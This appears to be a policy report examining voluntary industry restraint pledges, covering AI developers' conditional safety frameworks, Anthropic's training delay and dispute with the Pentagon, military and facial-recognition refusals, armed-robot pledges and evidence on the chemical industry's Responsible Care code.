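| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or is about to | Press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Others do not adopt similar protections | Nothing specific |
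| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it adds little to the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective |

OpenAI's clause is the easiest to check because it requires a rival's actual release and a public announcement. Google DeepMind's wording is general enough to justify almost any relaxation, since some developer will always have weaker protections. Neither company seems to have announced using its clause.

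### How one company's relaxation can spread

If a newcomer releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, a company with a clause like OpenAI's may relax its own safeguards a little. Another company might have ignored the newcomer, but it will find it harder to ignore a large and respected rival that has lowered its standards. If it relaxes its safeguards too, the next company can cite three examples. The newcomer would then have lowered the standard for the industry without having made any promise, even though every other company followed its own policy.

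Each company that loosens its promise because rivals have not held back will probably argue that it adds little to a risk that already exists. If ten developers each add an independent 1 percent chance of catastrophe, each can truthfully say that its contribution is small, but together they create a risk of nearly 10 percent. OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk is therefore weaker than it looks, unless OpenAI also counts the risk added by rivals who will follow its example.

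Clauses that depend on expectations are even riskier. Anthropic's 2024 wording allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. Two companies with such a clause could each relax their safeguards because they expected the other to, and both would turn out to be right. Companies are also likely to misjudge their rivals' safeguards, because they reveal so little about how they protect their model weights. The AI race experiment suggests that people may need little encouragement to follow a careless rival.

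Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. The clauses may already have spread this way. Anthropic broadened its clause in October 2024, Google DeepMind and OpenAI followed within six months, and Anthropic dropped its pause promise the next year. This sequence doesn't prove that any company copied another, since all three faced the same competition.

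### How the same clauses could support restraint

A conditional pledge can also keep standards high if companies start with strict safeguards. Two companies that follow the rule "match the safeguards our rival had last quarter" will stay strict if both start strict, but they will also stay lax if both start lax.

Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not keep up. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them only if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 safeguards regardless, which limits how far competition can lower its standards.

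To use such pledges for joint restraint, companies would need to start with strict terms and agree on what counts as a dangerous model and an adequate safeguard. Under the Seoul commitments, each company wrote its own framework instead. Companies would also need a trusted outsider to check whether the others were complying, so that they didn't have to act on rumours. METR or a government institute could do this, but the redactions at Anthropic show why it is difficult. As with arms inspections, the evidence that would reassure a rival may also help it catch up.

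### Models that companies held back

Companies have sometimes withheld a finished model without having promised to. These decisions are easier to judge than the pause pledge because each model stayed off the market for a known time.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. It published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Two researchers from Brown University had published their own replication in August. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The restriction lasted about nine months and cost OpenAI little money because it was not selling GPT-2.

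Anthropic finished its first version of Claude in 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up a race. It released Claude to the public in March 2023, about four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, explaining that the gap between Claude and what was already public had narrowed. This is the clearest case in which rivals' releases ended a company's restraint. The race had started anyway, so avoiding it was no longer a reason to wait.

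Rivals made less difference to OpenAI's decision to hold back Voice Engine, its voice-cloning tool. In March 2024 OpenAI revealed that the tool could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording, but gave access only to a few partners because of the risk of impersonation. Companies such as ElevenLabs were already selling voice cloning, so people could get the technology elsewhere. A year later OpenAI still had not released Voice Engine widely. It could probably wait because voice cloning was a sideline for the company.

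Anthropic's Mythos models mattered much more commercially. Constantin reports that Anthropic had them in February 2026 but restricted them to a small group of partners working on cyber defence until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in hacking. Amodei wrote that the delay "likely sacrificed a significant chunk" of a several-month lead.

Rivals do not seem to have forced Anthropic to release Mythos. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 in June, before its release, the model solved some difficult software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. Anthropic did not say until October that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. So Anthropic was probably still ahead when it ended the restriction, and its explanation that the safeguards were ready is believable.

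Anthropic's restriction of Mythos is the best evidence that an AI company can give up something it wants. But the restriction was short, and Anthropic could end it at any time. Anthropic also had a lead over its rivals, and a company gives up the least by holding back when it is ahead.

### The delay of November 2026

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next generation of models by at least six weeks. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that pretraining moved from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well it follows its users' intentions and human values). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident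 prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers improved.

The old policy would have required roughly this of a company whose security was not ready. But this time Anthropic chose the delay and its length itself, and could have chosen not to delay at all.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, rose about 7 percent when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since rumours of an Anthropic code-breaking breakthrough had circulated that weekend, but it does not support the idea that shareholders will punish any delay.

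Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models. Amodei wants a law that would make every company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic's voluntary wait is thus about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants for everyone. The difference is a rare measure of how much competitive pressure can shrink a pledge, though Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

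The 14-day wait is precise, but outsiders can't see which model Anthropic's researchers use on a given day. Evaluators working inside the company could see this. Amodei had committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators in September, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he says they have started work.

### Calls to slow down together

The first large call for joint restraint that year came from employees of AI companies. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, more than 1,100 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei followed in September with his first essay, in which he called for evaluators inside companies, joint control by industry and democratic governments over the pace of AI, and coordination with China on safety. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*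 (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

If these leaders are sincere, the race looks like an assurance game. But until a government acts, a company gives up nothing by supporting a slowdown that only the government can impose. According to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the leap in its Gemini models the day before Amodei's second essay appeared. This is consistent with its support for a joint slowdown, but it shows that Anthropic could fall behind if it waits alone.

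Amodei's second essay turned the idea into an outline for a law, with risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers "infeasible and undesirable". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. That worry is fair for any law that large companies ask for, but this one would also slow them down. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date.

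Critics doubt that a company can slow a race it is trying to lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as well as to adopt better safeguards. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's safeguards "woefully inadequate". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he praises the company for sometimes making substantial sacrifices to do the right thing, but finds it deeply disappointing at other times.

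The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a harsher statement on November 18, calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pause promise, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The following day, when Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and demanded a ban on AI that improves itself.

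Such criticism is one of the few penalties for withdrawing a voluntary promise, but it falls hardest on companies that promised a lot. The statement singled out Anthropic, although a year earlier OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do. A company could therefore conclude that never promising a pause is safer.

Anthropic announced its delay twelve days after the statement. Nolan presents Amodei's proposed waiting period as partly a response to the concerns of safety researchers and protesters. The statement was probably not the main cause, because Amodei had been calling for a slowdown since September and the company had been moving staff to safety work for months.

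## Refusals to sell AI to armies and police

On February 24, 2026, the day Anthropic published its policy without the pause promise, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei to let the military use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused two days later because it wanted to keep its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It has kept both limits, although the government has tried to remove the company from military work.

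A company that refuses to sell to an army or a police force faces pressure from the buyer as well as from its rivals. The buyer can offer more money, go to a competitor or, if it is a national government, punish the company for refusing. Companies have limited such sales in three main ways:

- An exit ends the product for every customer. Anyone who finds it still on sale has found a breach.
- A moratorium stops sales to certain customers, either for a set time or until something happens, such as a new law.
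- A contract term lets the sale go ahead but forbids some uses. Often only the buyer knows whether it is obeying.

### Google's weapons pledge

Google made its pledge because its staff rebelled. The company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against it in April 2018 and dozens resigned the next month. Google decided not to renew the contract, and on June 7 it published a list of AI applications that it would not "design or deploy". Google ruled out:

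- weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people"
- technology that collects or uses information for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms"

It also ruled out technology likely to cause overall harm or whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights. But it said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, recruitment and search and rescue.

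The phrase "principal purpose" let Google interpret its pledge narrowly. The pledge clearly covered software that steers a missile, but software that labels objects in video has many purposes, so Google could have argued that Maven complied. The surveillance clause was even looser because it relied on accepted norms, and governments have never agreed on what those are.

Google may still have lost some business because of the pledge. In October 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some required security certifications, so it might not have won anyway. By December 2022 it had a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*.

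In February 2025 Google removed its entire list of applications it would not pursue. *Responsible AI*, the post that announced the new principles, does not mention weapons or the deleted list. Google cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it. It still promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of its work substantially outweigh the risks. Nobody outside Google could show that it had broken a promise to make such an assessment.

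Competition is a believable reason, but the military market had also grown enormously. A Next Web article puts Google's Maven contract at a few million dollars. It values the Maven business of Palantir, the data analysis company that took over the work, at $13 billion.

### What Google sold in 2026 and what it declined

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human supervision. But Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The government can also ask Google to adjust the model's safety settings.

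About 600 employees had urged Google to refuse all classified work because they thought it could never find out how the military used its models for such work. They were probably right about that. The classified networks have no connection to the public internet, and The Next Web reports that Google can't see what users ask or what they do with the answers.

The protest had much less effect than the one over Maven, when about 4,000 people signed. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the new letter had collected around a thousand signatures by May and that Google told staff it "proudly" works with the military. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining position and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. By then, Google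 could also point out that several rivals had accepted similar terms.

In February 2026 Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones, although it had advanced in the competition. It officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records that linked the decision to an internal ethics review.

That decision is close to what the 2018 pledge would have required, since drone swarms are much more like weapons than a general-purpose model is. For the same reason, the pledge's weapons clause might well have allowed the classified Gemini deal. Google has withdrawn the pledge, but it is debatable whether it has since done anything the weapons clause ruled out. Google can now enter the next drone contest without breaking any public promise.

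### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

OpenAI banned military use through a contract term for its customers. *Experts fear OpenAI quiet deletion of the ban on use of ChatGPT* (Biddle, 2024) reports that until January 10, 2024, the company's usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new version dropped the mention of the military and barred users from harming themselves or others, with developing or using weapons as an example.

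No public dispute prompted the change. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* reports that OpenAI presented it as part of a rewrite to make the policy clearer and easier to remember. The company would not say whether the rule against harming others covered all military use. OpenAI told Army Technology that it was already working on cybersecurity with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the old wording left it unclear whether such work was allowed.

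The ban was a real problem for cyber defence work, but a one-line exception would have solved it. Deleting the ban made the policy less clear about all other military uses, such as help with planning an attack.

Defence contracts followed fairly quickly. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). Biddle obtained the paperwork through a lawsuit and reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) that all four companies had agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

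On February 27, 2026, as Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, OpenAI signed a deal to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes several protections. The models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and OpenAI operates its own classifiers, which it says let it independently verify that the military does not cross its red lines. But the contract permits use for "all lawful purposes".

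OpenAI's protections are better than Google's on paper. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, told Fortune that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the military wouldn't use its models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance, while Google's did not. He added that OpenAI had published less of its contract, so other clauses might undermine the guarantee. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) takes the harsher view that the deal allows anything the government considers legal. OpenAI probably gives up little for now by keeping its models off drones. A Google DeepMind researcher told Fortune that current language models are too slow and too large to run on one.

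The Intercept obtained a contract document that described military versions of OpenAI's models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was an early draft and that it had rejected the phrase. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The Pentagon promised to supply the correct version but had not done so when The Intercept published its article. OpenAI's denial is specific and may well be true, but outsiders can't confirm it while the relevant part of the later contract remains blacked out.

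OpenAI's deal led to a customer boycott of ChatGPT, dissent among staff and at least one senior resignation. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, so many people saw the timing as a betrayal. Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The company still remained one of the Pentagon's main suppliers.

### What Anthropic refused

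Anthropic never promised to stay out of military work. It was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, and the military used them for intelligence analysis and planning operations. Its contracts prohibited only two uses. In Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, they appear as:

- "Mass domestic surveillance", which Amodei considers incompatible with democratic values. Foreign intelligence work was allowed.
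- "Fully autonomous weapons", which select and attack targets without any human involvement. Amodei wrote that these might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough. He offered to help the Pentagon improve it.

These limits are narrower than Google's pledge or OpenAI's old ban. The weapons limit is also conditional, since Anthropic's main objection would no longer apply if the technology became reliable.

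In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. At the meeting on February 24 he gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept. According to Amodei, the Pentagon threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, label it a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to force the company to drop the limits. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, because one treats Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

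The Pentagon and Anthropic did not openly disagree about the uses themselves. DW quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Amodei said that, to his knowledge, the limits had never hindered the military's use of Claude. If both were right, keeping or removing the limits would have made little practical difference to either side.

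Anthropic and the Pentagon may have meant different things by mass surveillance. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Anthropic counted this as mass surveillance. If the Pentagon counted only surveillance that was already illegal, "any lawful use" would permit combining the records this way.

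### How the Pentagon responded

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3. The government had never before applied such a label to an American company. On March 6, his department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the later court opinion. President Trump also banned the company from the entire federal government.

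Anthropic offered to keep supplying Claude to the military at nominal cost during the transition, because American forces were in the middle of major combat operations (Amodei, 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*). The offer makes it harder to argue that Anthropic was using its position to control the military, but it also meant that the refusal put no immediate pressure on the Pentagon.

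The Pentagon had plenty of alternatives to Anthropic. On May 1 it announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, for lawful use of their AI on classified networks, according to MLex's *US DoD announces agreements with frontier AI companies for classified work* (2026). Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that by September 10 the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Anthropic's models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better", though he had an interest in saying so. The move took longer than the planned 180 days, which ended on September 2.

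Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because Hegseth had issued them under two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

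On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

The court's worry is reasonable for a model that can refuse a request in the middle of a battle. But it is a reason to buy a different model, which the Pentagon could have done by letting the contract end.

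On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The surviving designation still excludes Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. Anthropic does not seem to have given up either limit.

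### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic's contract was worth at most $200 million, but the company says the designation has cost it billions in lost business. Because it is suing, it has an interest in a high figure. In March, Amodei had said that the designation did not affect the vast majority of customers, and that even military contractors could use Claude for unrelated work.

Both claims could be true, because companies may avoid Anthropic's products even where the law lets them use them. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using the products entirely. A contractor that gets most of its income from the Pentagon has little reason to risk a mistake about which uses the law allows. Anthropic may have made up some of the loss from people who left ChatGPT in protest,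 though how much is unclear.

This is the strongest AI case so far of a signatory giving up something it wanted. Anthropic was already selling to the military, wanted to continue, and lost the business rather than change two clauses. Yet it withdrew its pause promise in the same week. One possible reason it kept the limits on military use but not the pause promise is that the limits required it to refuse one customer, while it could have lost its place among the leading developers by pausing.

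In the repeated game, a buyer that punishes refusal makes joint restraint much harder to sustain because it lowers $R$, the payoff for holding back together. With $T=5$, $P=1$ and $d=0.9$, reducing $R$ from 3 to 2 raises the detection rate needed from 0.11 to 0.33. At $d=0.6$, the same reduction means that even certain detection is no longer enough. A government can therefore break up a joint refusal by penalising the companies that hold out and rewarding the first to give in. OpenAI signed within a day of Anthropic's refusal.

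### Facial recognition and the police

Three companies restricted facial recognition within four days in June 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd and protests spread across the United States. Researchers had already shown that commercial face analysis software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Civil rights groups feared that police would arrest the wrong people or use the technology to identify protesters.

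| Company and date | Type of limit | Wording | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, June 8 | Exit | It "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" | A British government contract in 2023 that included face matching |
| Amazon, June 10 | Moratorium | "a one-year moratorium on police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology" | Extended in 2021 until further notice |
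| Microsoft, June 11 | Moratorium until a law passes | No sales to US police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights" | Written into the terms of its services |

IBM's exit looks the firmest, but its pledge covered only "general purpose" facial recognition. In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had won a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometrics system for Britain's Home Office, with face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM replied that this was not general-purpose software and that the system could not pick people out of a crowd on video. That answer is consistent with the text of the pledge, but many people who read in 2020 that IBM was leaving facial recognition would have been surprised by the contract.

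FedScoop reported in January 2024 that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service. Amazon denied that it had relaxed its moratorium, which it said applied to police use of the face comparison feature in criminal investigations. Rekognition can also find objects such as weapons in pictures, and the government had not disclosed any face matching, so there is no proof of a breach. But this description is narrower than Amazon's earlier wording, "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology", and outsiders can't see which features the FBI turns on.

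Microsoft said at the time that it did not sell facial recognition to American police departments, so its pledge confirmed an existing practice. Emails the American Civil Liberties Union released a week later showed Microsoft had earlier tried to sell the technology to the Drug Enforcement Administration, a federal agency that a promise about "police departments" did not clearly cover. In 2024 Microsoft also barred American police from using one of its main AI services for facial recognition.

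Amazon gave up very little money by pledging not to let police use Rekognition, its facial recognition software. Its best-known police customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, paid about $7 a month. Amazon would have struggled to check who was using the software, since its cloud chief, Andy Jassy, had said a few months before the pledge that he didn't know how many police departments used it. Police could still buy facial recognition from specialists such as NEC and Clearview AI. Clearview had built a search engine from billions of photographs taken from the web, and police were its main customers.

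Neither Amazon nor Microsoft seems to have announced an end to its moratorium, and Congress does not seem to have passed the law both said they wanted. Amazon had initially set its moratorium at one year because it thought that might be long enough for Congress to act. Amazon's extension shows how a moratorium can outlast its purpose without anyone deciding to make it permanent. A company can easily extend a moratorium for years if it loses almost nothing by waiting.

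### Armed robots

In October 2022 six robot makers (Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics) published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. They pledged to "not weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that runs them, and not to support others in doing so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk. They said they had no objection to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

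People had already begun attaching guns to commercial robots. In 2021 an art group mounted a paintball gun on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, and let strangers control it over the internet. In July 2022 a video from Russia showed what looked like a Unitree robot firing a submachine gun.

After the letter, militaries still armed robots that appeared to be Unitree's. US Marines fired a rocket launcher from one in a 2023 test. In 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers with rifle-carrying robot dogs on an exercise with Cambodia, and observers identified the robots as Unitree models. The company has denied selling to the Chinese military. Its cheaper robots cost a few thousand dollars and anyone could buy one online, so an army could get them through a reseller without the company's help.

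If Unitree's account is true, it may have kept the pledge even though its robots carried weapons for at least two armies. Disproving that account would require sales records that nobody outside the company has. Either way, the words "when possible" in the pledge let a manufacturer say that it couldn't have reviewed a customer it never dealt with.

Boston Dynamics has somewhat more control because its robots are expensive and need support. Its buyers must agree not to use Spot as a weapon, and the company has said a breach voids the warranty and ends updates and repairs. That could deter a police department that wants to keep the robot for years, but an army that needs it for one mission can ignore the warranty.

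Ghost Robotics, an important American rival of the six companies, sells robot dogs to armed forces and did not sign the letter. In 2021 another company had already displayed a rifle mounted on one of Ghost Robotics' machines. Armies therefore still had a willing supplier, as well as cheap robots they could convert. None of the six signatories seems to have withdrawn the pledge.

### Money, staff, rivals and control

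The judgements in this table are interpretations, particularly on revenue, because few of the companies have published what they lost.

| Refusal | Revenue forgone | Staff pressure | Rivals ready to supply | Control over use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | A few million dollars at first, later much more | Very strong | Yes, Palantir took over Maven | Good for projects it declined |
| OpenAI, until 2024 | Unknown | None visible | Some | It could close an account if it noticed a breach |
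| Anthropic, 2026 | Up to $200 million, and billions by its own account | No public revolt | Yes, at least seven companies | Its contract terms ended with the business |
| IBM, 2020 | Probably little | Little visible | Yes | Good for products it stopped selling |
| Amazon, 2020 | Very little | Some, from 2018 | Yes | It could block accounts but did not know all its police users |
| Microsoft, 2020 | Almost none | Some, from 2018 | Yes | Terms of service |
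| Robot makers, 2022 | Little for most | None visible | Yes, including Ghost Robotics | Poor after resale |

Staff pressure explains why Google made its pledge much better than it explains how long the pledge lasted. In 2018 employees could threaten to leave, and Google needed them more than it needed Maven. By 2026 the military market was larger and their threat was weaker. A pledge that depends on staff pressure therefore becomes less secure as staff lose bargaining power, unless they have persuaded the company to make it harder to withdraw.

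The police moratoria probably survived partly because they cost companies little. Anthropic is the exception, because it kept refusing even though that was expensive. But this is only one company over nine months, and it might still settle, since Trump said in April that a deal was "possible".

Rivals were almost always ready to supply the buyer, so one company's refusal rarely stopped an army or police force from getting the technology. A refusal could still delay the buyer, as the Pentagon's slow move away from Claude suggests, and keep the company's own staff from working on something they considered wrong. Those aims are worthwhile, but much smaller than keeping AI out of weapons.

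How much control a company keeps after a sale seems to depend mostly on how it delivers the product. The seller of a cloud service can update its safeguards and close accounts, at least if it can see the customer's activity, but it may not be able to do this on a sealed military network. Makers have almost no control over robots bought second-hand. As with governments' own pledges on military AI, it is much easier for an inspector to see the machine than to tell what its software will be used for.

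### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon argues that elected governments should decide how to use weapons and intelligence, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Anthropic accepts much of this argument. Amodei wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Google and OpenAI go further and describe supplying democratic armies as part of their duty.

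Some critics of military AI share the worry about corporate power. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that private corporations should not be making decisions in warfare that are the responsibility of states. Her objection applies to Anthropic's limits as well as to OpenAI's. She also worried about weak safeguards, so she was hardly defending the Pentagon's contracts.

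Amodei replies that the law has fallen behind the technology. Congress wrote the rules on buying personal data before AI could combine millions of records cheaply. A contract that allows every lawful use therefore allows uses that lawmakers didn't ban because they didn't anticipate them. Congress could fix this, but until it does, officials who often work in secret decide how the AI is used. The democratic argument is therefore a good reason to pass a law, but a weaker reason for a company to sell without conditions in the meantime.

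The kind of control the company wants also matters. A supplier that could switch off its model during a battle because it disliked the target would have dangerous power. Refusing in advance to sell for a certain purpose gives a company much less power, since the government can buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon did. Hegseth was free to choose another supplier, but the claim that he could also brand Anthropic a security risk for refusing is harder to defend. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

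A company that thinks governments should decide can also ask for a law that binds its rivals. Amazon and Microsoft both called for a law on facial recognition. Boston Dynamics backed a Massachusetts bill to ban armed robots, with exceptions for the military and its suppliers. Under those exceptions, armies could still arm robots, which the robot makers had promised not to help them do, so the law might not replace the pledge even if the bill passed.

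## Industry codes with and without sanctions

The robot makers' letter set no penalty for a company that broke it. Older industries have tried codes with and without penalties, in some cases for decades. The chemical and nuclear codes mostly commit companies to do things, such as cutting waste or training operators, so they are not pure restraint pledges. But they have years of data on how members behaved after joining, which the AI cases lack.

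### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In American polls, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. The main American trade association responded in 1989 by adopting Responsible Care, a code that began in Canada, and requiring every member to follow it.

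The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could meet the code's requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A company that ignored the code saved the cost of cleaning up and risked little more than embarrassment in front of other executives.

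King and Lenox tested whether the code worked anyway. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from the Toxic Release Inventory, a government database of factories' toxic emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

Chemical companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary code. Members didn't improve faster than non-members once the code was in place, and in the simpler analyses they improved significantly more slowly. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox allowed each firm its own baseline, but that method relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the study. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period,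 so members could truthfully report great progress. But the decline sped up after 1990 because non-members improved faster, while members continued at roughly their old pace.

This comparison still suffers from the selection problem, since dirty companies might have improved slowly whether or not they joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve it by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing about that plant has changed. Differences in membership that arise this way give a fairer test of the code.

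A study of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001 estimated that membership in the code raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside it. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of reductions.

The size of that effect is uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, used data from 2,735 plants and measured pollution per employee. It found no reduction on average, and only some of its tests showed an increase, of 7 to 9 percent. The method also assumes that Dow doesn't carry cleaner technology from New Jersey to Louisiana. If Dow did, the estimate would make the code look better than it was, so this can't explain the increase. There is fairly strong evidence that Responsible Care failed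 to cut pollution, but weaker evidence that it made pollution worse.

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used similar data but found that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 percent. A second method, matching members with similar non-members, gave an effect less than a quarter as large. Even this smaller effect would have saved about $180 million a year.

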